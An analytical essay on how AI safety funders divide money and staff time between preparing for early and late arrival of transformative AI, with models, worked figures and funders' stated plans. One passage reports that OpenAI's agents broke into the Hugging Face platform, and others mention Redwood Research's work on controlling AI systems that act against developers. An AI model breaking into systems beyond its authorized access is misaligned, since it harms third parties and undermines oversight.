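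A funder who plans to pay for slow work later also needs some assets whose value doesn't depend on AI's success, because a crash in AI shares could shrink their budget just when that work becomes more worthwhile.

Even a rich funder needs staff to spend well. Coefficient Giving describes a choice between giving more to existing grantees and helping to create new organisations, which compete for its grantmakers' limited time. New organisations take far more work per dollar at first, though they can absorb more money and do more good later. This slows a late change of direction, however much money the funder has. A funder that decides in 2030 to build up a field will first have to find founders, and in some cases persuade them to leave other jobs.

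### Knowing when to switch

The plan-first argument also needs a point at which the team stops preparing for an early arrival. The obvious signal is that time has passed and AI hasn't transformed anything, but this signal can be surprisingly weak. Take Greenblatt's forecast of 25 percent within two and a half years and 50 percent within five. If the first two and a half years pass without fully automated AI research and he learns nothing else, the chance for the next two and a half is

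$$\frac{0.50-0.25}{1-0.25} \approx 33\% ,$$

which is higher than the chance he started with. He would then have more reason to work on short timelines than before. Someone with such a distribution who waits for early arrival to become unlikely could put off the slow work for many years, and each postponement would look reasonable at the time.

On Ord's distribution, three uneventful years would raise the chance for the following two years only from 10 to 11 percent. He doesn't expect the uncertainty to clear up until the events are very close.

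Evidence about AI progress is more informative than the calendar, but it is noisy. A team that followed Lifland's median would have switched to slow projects in late 2025, just before the evidence for short timelines strengthened. Berger noticed a possible lull in mid-2025, followed by faster progress. He jokes in the Coefficient Giving letter that timelines seem to lengthen in summer and shorten in winter.

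Suppose there is only a 70 percent chance that the team ever makes the switch, because it might miss the signal, run out of money or prefer its old work. The field's expected loss from coming second then rises from 42 to 59 percent. If the chance of early arrival is 30 percent, the plan would have to be about 1.4 times as valuable as the field to come first. A funder who likes the argument for starting with short timelines should therefore ask who will make the switch and on what date they will next consider it.

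### Rebalancing a portfolio

Funders can pay different people to do both kinds of work at the same time, and change the split as they learn. They can decide in advance which observations would lead them to change it. A second report from inside an AI company showing that AI is speeding up AI development would favour short timelines. Several model generations with little improvement on long, untidy tasks, or a binding international pause that looked likely to last, would favour longer ones.

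How far an observation should move the portfolio depends on how much more likely it is if AI arrives early than if it arrives late, or vice versa. Suppose a funder gives early arrival a 30 percent chance, then sees a year of stagnation that is three times as likely if AI arrives late. The odds of early arrival fall from 3:7 to 1:7, which is a probability of 12.5 percent. A disappointing product launch might be only slightly more likely if AI arrives late, in which case it should change the portfolio very little.

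Observations about leverage also matter. If governments began spending billions on safety at today's companies, work aimed at short timelines would be less neglected even if nobody's forecast changed. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving concluded that more capable AI had made experimental safety research more tractable, and that progress now depended mainly on funding and talent. It invited applications, simplified its approval process and gave $157 million for technical safety in 2025, up from $46 million the year before. A large funder can more than triple one kind of spending within a year, at least where researchers are ready to take the money.

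Existing commitments slow a change of course. Suppose 60 percent of a funder's grant money is for short timelines, an equal share of the grants in each area expires each year, and new evidence lowers the target to 30 percent. With one-year grants, the funder can reach the target at the next renewal. With three-year grants, only a third of the money becomes available each year, so the short-timeline share can fall only to 40 percent after one year and can't reach 30 percent until the second. With five-year grants, reaching the target takes three years. Decisions about hiring and degrees take even longer to change, because a funder can't easily turn a policy expert into an engineer, and a student who leaves halfway through a PhD loses much of its value.

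Making every grant short would solve this but harm the slow projects. Suppose a five-year project has to apply for renewal four times, and each time there is a 20 percent chance that its funder has become more worried about early arrival and cancels it. The project then has a 41 percent chance of finishing, even if AI never arrives. On Ord's forecast, the risk that AI arrives too soon would reduce the project's value by only 20 percent, so cancellation is the larger risk.

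That is a good reason to give slow projects several years of funding upfront and keep the rest of the budget flexible. A funder might commit a fifth of its budget to them for five years and review the rest annually. If it later concludes that AI is close, it can redirect up to 80 percent of its spending without abandoning a half-built field. If it concludes that AI is far off, the field will already have been growing for a few years. The fifth is only an example. The funder should choose its own figure before the next alarming or disappointing result, because people who have just revised their timelines are poor judges of how long the revision will last.

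## Division of labour among people and organisations

A field can spread its effort across AI arrival dates while each of its members prepares for only one, even if they are very unsure when AI will arrive. If fifty researchers write emergency plans for 2028 and another fifty build a research community for 2045, the field covers both dates, and each researcher has time to become good at one kind of work. Ord, writing for Forethought, thinks uncertainty about timelines matters even more for this shared portfolio than for one person's contribution.

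### Who should prepare for which date

Take a researcher inside a leading AI company and a student. If the insider prepares for an early arrival, she produces 10 units of good if AI comes early. If she prepares for a late one, she produces 8 if it comes late. The student would produce 1 or 4. Work for the wrong date produces nothing, and both agree that the probability of early arrival is *p*. The insider should prepare for it when

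$$10p > 8(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > 44\% ,$$

and the student when

$$p > 4(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > 80\% .$$

At any probability between 44 and 80 percent, the insider and the student should prepare for different dates, even though they agree about timelines. The insider is better at both kinds of work, but she gives up only 0.8 units of late work for each unit of early work, while the student gives up 4. Economists call this comparative advantage. The table shows what the pair would achieve at a probability of 60 percent.

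| Arrangement | Good if early | Good if late | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider on early, student on late | 10 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Both on early | 11 | 0 | 6.6 |
| Each splits their time equally | 5.5 | 6 | 5.7 |
| Both on late | 0 | 12 | 4.8 |
| Insider on late, student on early | 1 | 8 | 3.8 |

Specialising would be better even if the pair had no idea what *p* was and wanted 4 units of late work as insurance. They could get those 4 units by each spending a third of their time on late work, but they would then have 7.3 units for an early arrival, compared with 10 if they specialised. If early work kept half its value after a late arrival, the range of *p* in which they should choose different dates would widen to between 23 and 78 percent.

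In a larger field returns diminish, so the right choice also depends on what everyone else is doing. Let $e_i$ be what person *i* would produce by preparing for an early arrival and $l_i$ what they would produce by preparing for a late one, and let *E* and *L* be the field's total output for each date. With equal stakes and logarithmic returns, that person should prepare for an early arrival if

$$\frac{e_i}{l_i} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{E}{L} .$$

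People with the highest ratios should take up early work first. As they do, *E* rises and *L* falls, until nobody else has reason to join them. If the field has equal numbers of insiders and students, and *p* is 30 percent, then 45 percent of the insiders should prepare for an early arrival, while the other insiders and all the students prepare for a late one. With constant returns, everybody would prepare for a late arrival.

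Delaney's career advice follows the same logic. He thinks staff at leading AI developers and people in important government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on how likely each date is. A sixteen-year-old on the usual route will finish university in about 2032. If AI arrives in 2028, they will have contributed nothing, but the field will have lost only the little they could have done by then. Forethought likewise considers outreach to school and college students much less valuable if AI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035 or 2045.

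The insider has even more reason to prepare for an early arrival if another developer may be leading by 2045. If this cuts her late output from 8 to 4, she should prepare for an early arrival once its probability exceeds 29 percent, rather than 44 percent. But job titles are a crude guide. Some people inside AI companies have no influence over safety, and a student who can already run useful experiments has no reason to wait for a degree.

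AI companies and outside researchers can divide the work too. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK AI Security Institute oversees. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company said that leading developers are uniquely placed to do research that requires advanced models and large amounts of computing. It wanted independent research to include work that would matter even if today's main methods stopped scaling. Advanced AI would probably arrive later in that case, so this work would help prepare for longer timelines.

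This division makes sense for experiments that only a developer can run, but it is also convenient for OpenAI because it leaves the company studying its own systems. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research to help investigate, as Stan reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). This is short-timeline work, and readers have more reason to trust the findings because the investigators didn't work for OpenAI.

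### People with skills and people with money

Forethought applies the idea of comparative advantage to labour and money. To prevent AI takeover, it thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may do the most good by focusing on short timelines, while funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035. It expects skilled people to be scarcer than money on short timelines, and funders to struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well.

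A shortage of skilled workers in the early scenario can be a reason for workers to focus on that scenario and for funders to focus on the late one. Suppose, as a simple model, that the good a field does is proportional to the square root of the product of its skilled labour and its money. If there is nine times as much money per skilled worker in the early scenario as in the late one, the next worker does three times as much good in the early scenario, but the next dollar does only a third as much.

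Forethought published this in January 2026, and grantmaking has since grown very fast. Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. It approved a $10 million grant for an institute of mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation, and gave $160 million to a new alignment research organisation.

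There also seem to be more good projects to fund than before. Zvi Mowshowitz has helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is the entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn. In 2021, Mowshowitz had trouble finding worthy applicants. By 2025, he writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, many of the good ones were outgrowing what the fund could support.

So a funder can put hundreds of millions of dollars into work for fairly short timelines more easily than Forethought's advice might suggest. Tens of billions would be harder. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the field's main funders, and its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Many of the figures are guesses, and the totals count some money twice. If giving grew at the same rate in 2027, the total for 2026 and 2027 would be about $8 billion. Grantees will also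 spend the money more slowly than funders commit it. Coefficient Giving's recommended grant of more than $70 million to Redwood covers two years, and its $68 million for the research group Epoch AI covers three.

Forethought was right to expect a shortage of people. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and it is trying to persuade employees of AI companies to leave and start new organisations. This suggests dividing the advice differently, between grantmakers' time and their money. Grantmakers who know the field well are scarce skilled workers, and may do most good by finding projects for short timelines. The argument for looking towards 2035 applies to the money they don't have time to allocate.

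Funders may soon have much more money to allocate. Stan reports that Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. Anthropic has since done so. The estimate covers all charitable causes, but even a tenth of it would be more than twice what the AI safety field is receiving in 2026.

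Some kinds of work will reach the limit of the money they can use sooner than others. Leicht, in *The Flood*, argues that only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington can use the new money. Donors could give those few more than they can handle and provoke a political backlash, or they could hold off. Overfunding a lobbying campaign could leave its cause worse off, whereas a research group may just waste the extra money. Leicht would like people to build a wider set of organisations before the money arrives, which requires people with the right experience.

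### Funders who respond to each other

How a funder should divide its money depends on what other funders do, and they may change their plans in response. Suppose two funders have 50 units each, and both want the field to spend 60 on preparing for AI that arrives early and 40 on preparing for AI that arrives late. At first, each gives 30 to early work and 20 to late work. One then moves 10 units from late to early work. The other moves 10 units from early to late work to make up the shortfall, which returns the field's totals to 60 and 40.

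When the funders disagree, the same behaviour leads them to specialise. If one wants 80 units spent on an early arrival and the other wants 40, each keeps correcting for the other until the first spends everything on early work and the second spends everything on late work. The field ends up with an even split that neither wanted and that reflects the size of their budgets more than their beliefs.

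A small funder's choice between early and late work may have no effect. For example, the funder that wants 80 units spent on early work might have a budget of 90, and the other a budget of 10. If the small funder backs late work, the large one spends 80 on early work and 10 on late work. If the small funder backs early work, the large one spends 70 on early work and 20 on late work. In both cases, the total is 80 for early work and 20 for late work. This is a practical concern because one funder, Coefficient Giving, provides more than half the field's money.

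Real funders don't adjust this precisely, because they can't see every private grant and they take months to change their plans. They will probably offset only part of a smaller funder's shift. A smaller funder can also choose work that the large one can't support. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* points out that political candidates and some partisan groups can't accept certain kinds of institutional money, so they need small donors.

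The same problem affects decisions about when to spend. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a funder who each year spends some money on safety research or on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research and influence make the world better prepared, and the chance that AI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates of AGI.

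Cook and Corlouer concluded that the AI safety field should spend faster. They found that with a median AI arrival date of 2030 and a hard safety problem, the best spending rate during the 2020s was about 35 percent of the funder's capital a year. With a median of 2040 and medium difficulty, it was about 12 percent. They estimated that actual spending was no more than 3 percent.

Their model assumes that one funder controls all the money. A commenter who had studied spending over time as a game thought the approach was largely right for such a funder, provided that AI developers and other outsiders would behave the same way whatever the funder did. A funder with only part of the money has to predict how the others will react. That turns the calculation into a game, and games quickly become too hard to solve as the modeller adds realistic detail.

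For example, suppose the field's best rate is 12 percent. One funder owns 20 of the field's 100 units of capital, and the others spend 3 percent of their 80, or 2.4 units. To bring the total to 12, the funder would have to spend 9.6 units, which is 48 percent of its own capital. But if the others respond by spending nothing, the total is only 9.6, and a quarter of the funder's spending has replaced theirs. A funder that spent 12 percent of its own capital would be misapplying the model, because that rate is for the field as a whole.

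Cook replied that treating the field as one actor works well enough, because its members share the goal of avoiding a catastrophe and their work probably changes AI companies' behaviour very little. The commenter conceded that Cook might be right, but had also found mistakes large enough to make the model's percentages unreliable. The simplification seems riskier now, because newly rich employees of AI companies may share the field's goal but disagree about AI timelines, and few of them will know what the others plan to give.

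Funders can reduce these problems by making promises to each other. According to Manifund, when Lightcone Commons, a new platform for joint grant rounds, announced its first round, Tallinn's $10 million was conditional on other people giving another $10 million. Under this kind of condition, a gift from someone else helps bring in Tallinn's money instead of giving him a reason to withdraw it.

Funders can also specialise openly. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals run with the funder Macroscopic Ventures, offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. Delaney associates this kind of policy work with medium and longer timelines, but Astralis warns in the call that the time to do it is running out. Two funders can therefore support a neglected subject together without agreeing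 that AI will arrive late.

Grantees can coordinate as well. Founders Pledge gave $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit that runs coordination groups for roughly 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity. The groups share intelligence and align their strategies. This coordination costs little compared with the grants it could improve, but people who align their strategies may also make the same mistakes.

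Some gaps in AI safety work remain even when everyone knows about them. China matters more if AI arrives late, yet independent AI safety work there "has basically no money", according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. The country has hundreds of billionaires, but its charity law puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party and makes independent organisations hard to fund. A foreign funder specialising in China would face the same obstacle.

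### Different beliefs and shared forecasts

Disagreement about AI timelines can spread a field's work across early and late arrival dates without anyone planning it. Suppose five equally skilled people put the probability of early arrival at 20, 30, 45, 60 and 75 percent, and each prepares for the date they think more likely. Two will prepare for an early arrival and three for a late one, without needing to agree or even talk to each other.

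If they all defer to the group's average of 46 percent, all five prepare for a late arrival. If a new report then raises each person's own estimate by 10 percentage points, the average rises to 56 percent and all five switch at once. Without deference, the same report would lead only one person to switch, leaving three preparing for an early arrival and two for a late one.

The average, 46 percent, may well be a better estimate than any of the five individual ones, but it is a mistake for each person to act on it as if nobody else will. If the five people could see each other's choices and knew that returns diminish, they would divide the work even with identical beliefs. People who defer to the same forecast therefore need more coordination than people who make their own.

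Deference also makes a consensus look better supported than it is. If *n* people's forecasts have equally large errors, and the average correlation between those errors is $\rho$, their average is only as accurate as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 9. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 2.

Nobody has measured the correlation within AI safety, but there are reasons to think it is high. Levin, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, largely defers to Greenblatt on timelines, and a single METR report moved several prominent forecasts within days in November 2026. Greenblatt usually states probabilities closer to what he would believe without deferring to others, because he wants to avoid cascades in which people mostly copy each other. Forecasters who do this give everyone else more information, and readers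 can still average the forecasts.

A large funder can support work based on different timelines by giving several people their own budgets. According to Manifund, SFF has about 40 "Speculators", each with roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants. A Speculator who expects AI in 2028 can fund work suited to that timeline without having to persuade one who expects it in 2045.

However, a harmful project can get funded because a single person misjudged it. If an applicant could ask 40 people, each with an independent 5 percent chance of approving the project, there would be an 87 percent chance that at least one approved it. SFF now asks a panel of outside organisations for non-binding opinions on disputed grants in its main process.

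Separate budgets do less to protect the field if the same few people fund them. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, also provided $29 million of SFF's $63 million main round in 2026 and funds Lightcone Commons. SFF and Lightcone Commons use their own evaluators, so they can still reach different judgements, but a fall in his wealth could affect all three funders at once.

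Tallinn's wealth might fall at the same time. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have a great deal invested in AI, as the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the leading companies certainly do. One person Chen consulted thought there was a more than 10 percent chance that the value of leading AI companies would crash within two years. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth far less if AI had stalled.

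That is plausible for emergency work on today's systems, but slow projects would still need money after a crash. Astralis is probably less exposed than most funders. It accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, according to Manifund, though its other donors may well own shares in those companies.

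## How funders have described their allocations

No major AI safety funder appears to have published a breakdown of its spending by AI timeline. Funders publish strategies, spending totals by subject and descriptions of their teams, and they sometimes mention when they expect transformative AI. Readers can use this information to compare funders' plans with their spending, but not to work out how much they spend preparing for transformative AI in 2028 and how much for 2045.

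Coefficient Giving, which called itself Open Philanthropy until November 2025, matters most because it provides more than half the field's money. If it moved 20 percent of its AI money from work on short timelines to work on long ones, the field's split would shift by more than 10 percentage points. A funder with 2 percent of the money could shift the split by at most two points.

### Coefficient Giving's stated policy

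In his annual letter of March 2026, Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, called its approach to AI diversified. He described it as "spreading our bets" and supporting work that seemed "robustly good across many different futures", with no single theory of how to make AI go well. He didn't say how much good a project has to do in its worst future, so it isn't clear whether one that would achieve nothing before 2030 could qualify.

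Berger also wrote that the organisation's leaders had recently been paying more attention to short timelines. He had half expected AI progress to slow in each of the last few years, and people who expected AGI soon had made better predictions than he had. Early in 2025, Coefficient Giving set a goal of being able to respond faster if AI arrived soon. By the time of the letter, Claire Zabel, who previously ran its programme for bringing people into work on global catastrophic risks, was building a team for this.

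That spring, Coefficient Giving was hiring for the new group, Short Timelines Special Projects, alongside its teams for AI policy, biosecurity and training people. According to Claire Zabel's staff profile, the group looks for and carries out new projects that she thinks would be especially helpful if transformative AI arrived soon.

In September, Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, wrote that Zabel's team plans for AI arriving within the next few years, while the organization's other AI teams each cover a theme and hedge across timelines. She doesn't say whether she means hedging in the strict sense or only diversifying.

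Oehlsen's own timelines had shortened because of progress in AI models, coding agents, AI companies' revenue, and her daily use of AI. She was still uncertain, and thought most of the organisation's work was worth doing even if AI took a long time to arrive. That is a fairly weak claim about allocation, because a grant can be worth making on long timelines even if a different grant would do much more good.

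Coefficient Giving's staff estimated leverage in a 2024 internal survey, from which Levin adapted his multipliers, but the organisation hasn't published an allocation based on these estimates. Producing one may have become harder because Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, three of its longest-serving staff on broad questions of AI strategy, left in 2025. Berger wrote that there is a large gap between a good theoretical paper and a funding plan, and that rebuilding a research team to close it might be a priority for 2026.

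### Earlier statements with numbers

Funders have sometimes been more specific about dates. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) quotes his co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 gave at least a 10 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. That left up to a 90 percent chance that it would arrive after 2036 or never.

The organisation's early grants suited that distribution. Berger's 2026 letter says they went mainly to training programmes and young research centres, which had a lot of freedom to explore. These projects take years to produce results, so they made sense for a funder who thought AI would probably arrive after 2036. The largest early grant was an exception, going to OpenAI's nonprofit. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that Coefficient Giving's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave it $30 million in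 2017 through their foundation.

Karnofsky presented his 10 percent estimate as a reason to take AI seriously, not as a guide to dividing a budget. A funder can't work out from a single probability for a 20-year period how much to spend on its first five years. But the estimate does show that a funder can have reason to start early on a fairly unlikely scenario. Anyone who had waited until arrival by 2036 looked more likely than not would have missed most of the last decade's chances to build up the field.

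In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered large prizes for arguments that would change its probabilities for AI, including those for the arrival of AGI, and explained how such changes would affect its giving. FTX collapsed that November, before the contest ended. The idea was still a good one, because it is much easier to check whether a funder's giving follows its beliefs when the funder says in advance which changes of belief would change its giving. Neither Berger's letter nor Oehlsen's post includes probabilities or thresholds like these.

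### How much money has moved

Coefficient Giving publishes its totals by subject. The technical safety figures in the table come from Berger's 2026 letter and are presumably included in the first row.

| Kind of work | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Technical AI safety | $46 million | $157 million | No figure published |
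| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |

Most of this growth is recent. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed slightly more to the work in the first row than in all of 2025. Most of its grants of over $20 million for global catastrophic risks also date from 2026.

Totals by subject don't show how funding is split across timelines, because each subject includes work that could be useful at different times. A training programme can prepare someone for a safety job within a year, and that person may still be working in the field in 2045. Security funding can protect one company's current systems or pay for methods that any developer could use later.

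Even individual grants are hard to classify by timeline. Oehlsen names three especially large ones. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do rigorous alignment research. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $68 million for Epoch AI. Redwood studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their developers, which seems most useful for systems similar to today's. Epoch tracks AI progress, which helps on any timeline.

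Resolution's grant could count as early or late work, depending on how soon its research produces something that developers can use. If Redwood's grant counts as early work and Epoch's doesn't, counting Resolution's as early raises the early share of the three grants from about 23 percent to about 77 percent. An outsider who knew the size and purpose of every grant could therefore still disagree with Coefficient Giving about how much of its money was for short timelines.

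Grant length doesn't settle the question either. Redwood's grant covers two years and Epoch's covers three, but a funder worried about 2028 might promise several years of pay to persuade good people to leave secure jobs immediately. Long grants also make annual totals a poor measure of activity. These two add $138 million to one year's commitments but, spread evenly over their terms, pay for about $58 million of work a year.

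The totals may also partly reflect other donors' preferences. Donors other than Good Ventures (Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation) provided about 15 percent of the funds that the organisation raised or directed in 2024, and more than $200 million of the total of over $1 billion in 2025. Berger warned that it was becoming less accurate to see the organisation as a single funder whose leaders decide everything. These other donors prefer different causes, and their money can't always move between causes.

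The mix of grants also depends on what applicants propose. Berger says that Coefficient Giving has usually tried to fund any opportunity that does enough good per dollar, regardless of the strategy behind it. If most applicants propose projects for the next three years, most grants may therefore go to such projects, even if the grantmakers have broad timelines. The organisation is now creating more projects itself, so its own views about timing have more influence.

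### Plans and spending in 2026

Coefficient Giving's plans for 2026 changed quickly. In March, Berger warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because some teams would be creating organisations that could grow in 2027 and 2028. By spring, it expected to give about $1 billion to AI safety and biosecurity together. In September, it expected to give more than $1 billion to AI alone, nearly three times the 2025 total. Its stated plans were a poor guide to its spending even six months later, at least in a year when the field changed this fast.

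How fast donors spend their fortune may indicate their priorities better than any single plan. In late 2025, Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune at about $11 billion and Good Ventures' assets at about $10 billion. The couple had given more than $600 million in their latest fiscal year, or about 3 percent of the combined $21 billion. So far in 2026, Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety, biosecurity and charities that GiveWell recommends total at least $2.15 billion, or about 10 percent of that sum. If the couple funded all of these commitments and their assets earned 5 percent a year, the money would last about 14 years at this pace.

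Fourteen years would be fast for people in their early forties who had aimed to give their fortune away within their lifetimes. But the estimate is rough, because other donors supply part of the money, Coefficient Giving will pay many of the grants over several years, and the value of the couple's investments may have changed substantially. The couple have also said they want to give as quickly as they can, so faster spending doesn't necessarily mean they expect AI sooner.

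### Two reasons to spend faster

Oehlsen gives two main reasons for speeding up AI grants: transformative AI may arrive sooner than many experts had expected, and a wave of new donors may be coming, so the field will need organisations that can use their money well. She says nobody knows how much money will come or when, but organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar is worth more to them now than in two years.

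Suppose a research group starts with 10 people in 2026 and can double each year without losing quality. By 2028 it has 40 people, and a new donor can pay for all of them. If nobody founds the group until 2028, the same donor can pay for only 10 people that year, however much money is available. Founding it in 2026 therefore makes the later donor's money more useful, even if AI doesn't arrive until 2045.

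Coefficient Giving's health grants suggest that the second reason matters a good deal. It directed $87 million to charities recommended by GiveWell in 2024 and committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, a more than elevenfold increase, compared with about sixfold for the AI work. Reid (2026) explains in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures expect much more philanthropic money in the coming years and want to create projects that future donors can expand. Malaria grants don't obviously depend on when AI will arrive, so some of the increase in AI spending would probably have happened even if timelines hadn't changed.

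The two reasons can also favour different grants. If AI arrives in 2027, the most useful grants are those that produce results before then, and an organisation that only becomes large in 2028 will be too late. If the aim is to prepare for new donors, an organisation that can grow tenfold by 2029 may be worth more than one that does excellent work now but can't expand. A funder that gives both reasons, as Oehlsen does, may be making some grants for each.

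The Transformative AI Fund, which opened in August 2026, relies much more on the argument about new donors. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could increase the amount people intend to give by $37 billion to $100 billion a year. Ransohoff expects much of the early money to fund work on making the arrival of advanced AI go well, and thinks the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether enough organisations exist to use the money. The fund accepts that most of its grants will achieve little and that a few big successes will have to justify the rest.

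This looks like a reasonable bet as long as the grants are small compared with the money that might follow. The main risk is that the new donors come late or have other priorities. A group that a small grant helped start would then have to compete for the money already in the field.

### Grantmakers' time

Coefficient Giving says it is short of staff, not money. According to its spring hiring post, the average grantmaker is responsible for more than $10 million a year, and many handle more than $50 million in their first year. Giving away $1 billion would take 100 people at the lower rate and 20 at the higher one.

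Creating new projects takes more of grantmakers' time. Lawsen, a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's AI policy team, wrote in *More on Deferral* in May 2026 that much of the work he considered most important wasn't coming in as applications. Grantmakers had to work out what was missing, then find someone to run it. They also had to know the subject well enough to judge conflicting advice. Lawsen had faced decisions worth tens of millions of dollars on which two of the world's leading experts disagreed.

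Suppose a grantmaker can give $50 million a year to existing organisations but only $10 million to new ones. A funder that puts $200 million of a $1 billion annual budget into new organisations then needs 20 grantmakers for those grants and 16 for the other $800 million. New organisations receive 20 percent of the money but take up about 56 percent of the grantmakers' time. A rushed funder will be tempted to renew existing grants, so its portfolio will tend to keep the same mix of short, medium and long timelines after its beliefs have changed.

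That could work against projects aimed at either short or long timelines. A new research community in China needs a grantmaker's attention, and so does an emergency project that nobody has proposed. Coefficient Giving has tried to save time by shortening its investigations. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving is also looking for founders through *Project Tailwind*, a call for new AI safety initiatives. In September, Oehlsen acknowledged the need to balance fast growth with neglected priorities that take a lot of time.

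The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made small grants since 2017, closed in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF*, a post by one of its managers, argues that the field's greatest need is to get better at noticing important considerations that others have missed and acting on them, not to find more time for evaluating grants. The author doubts that people who spend all their time on grants are well placed to develop this insight. The fund had relied on people who spent most of their working time on research, policy or running organisations.

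This disagreement is probably smaller than it first appears, because Lawsen also wants grantmakers to understand a field in depth and notice its gaps, not just process applications. The two funders disagree more about who can do this. Coefficient Giving is hiring full-time staff for it, while the Long-Term Future Fund's managers thought they did it better because they had other jobs. The part-time model has an advantage for a funder considering timelines, because people doing different kinds of work may notice different evidence about when AI will arrive. But the post has no data on whether part-time evaluators choose better grants.

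### What other funders have said

Jaan Tallinn, who made his money as an early engineer of Skype and Kazaa, has funded AI safety for longer than most. In April 2025, a reader asked him whether he had a plan for giving away the rest of his money given his timelines. He replied in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, "no plan, my timelines are quite uncertain", and added that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it wouldn't be obvious what to spend it on.

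His second remark is a useful correction to much of the theory, because a funder who became certain that AI would arrive in 2027 would know which scenario to prepare for but might still lack projects worth funding. Tallinn's donations paid for $51 million of grants in 2024, about 30 percent of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year. Under a five-year pledge, his minimum for the year was the value of 20,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether at the year's lowest price, which came to $42 million. The minimum therefore depended on the price of ether, not on his AI timelines.

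The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises Tallinn, organises its money by theme and by values. For 2026, it planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million, about half of it through a main track. It planned to give a tenth each to two other tracks, on preventing concentrations of power and on using AI to help disadvantaged people, and to three separate rounds, for climate change, animal welfare and enhancing human abilities. The main round ended up far larger than planned, partly because Moskovitz contributed.

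SFF doesn't state a view on timelines, but some of these themes imply one. Enhancing human intelligence so that people can keep up with AI would probably take decades to have much effect, so a grant for it makes most sense on long timelines. A full SFF funding round takes six to eight months, while organisations that win one of its "speculation grants" usually have the money within a month of approval.

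The Long-Term Future Fund gave out just under $35 million in about nine years through more than 820 grants, averaging around $43,000 each. Coefficient Giving committed ten times that total to AI safety in August 2026 alone. But small grants can matter disproportionately, since many organisations got their first money from the fund. When its managers closed the fund, they did not break down its grants by timeline. They planned to distribute up to three quarters of the remaining money themselves, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform for joint grant rounds. The rest, about $1 million, went to start the Transformative AI Fund, which will mostly make grants of less than $150,000.

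The OpenAI Foundation could become a much larger funder than any of these. It controls OpenAI and owns 26 percent of it, a stake worth around $130 billion in March 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). That month the foundation promised to give at least $1 billion within a year for health research, "AI resilience" and other causes. AI resilience includes making models safer, protecting young users, and preparing for natural and AI-enabled biological threats, so only part of the money is for AI safety as most of the field understands it.

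*OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (WTOP News, 2026) notes that the foundation set no time frame when it pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience in October 2025. Giving away the $25 billion at $1 billion a year would take 25 years. That doesn't show that the foundation has long timelines, because the $1 billion was a minimum for a period when it was still hiring its leaders. It had given only $7.6 million in 2024. When its chair, Bret Taylor, announced the $1 billion, he spoke of preparing society as AI advances but didn't say when he expected advanced AI to arrive.

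Small donors have made some of the plainest statements about timing. Greg Colbourn gave $180,000 to PauseAI, a campaign to halt the development of more powerful AI, and wrote in *Greg Colbourn's Shortform* that such efforts were almost the only way to survive the next five to ten years. A 2024 post, *Funding circle aimed at slowing down AI*, invited donors to back strategies that aimed to show results within about a year. That rule excludes nearly all the slow projects that Ord recommends, but outsiders can at least see which projects qualify.

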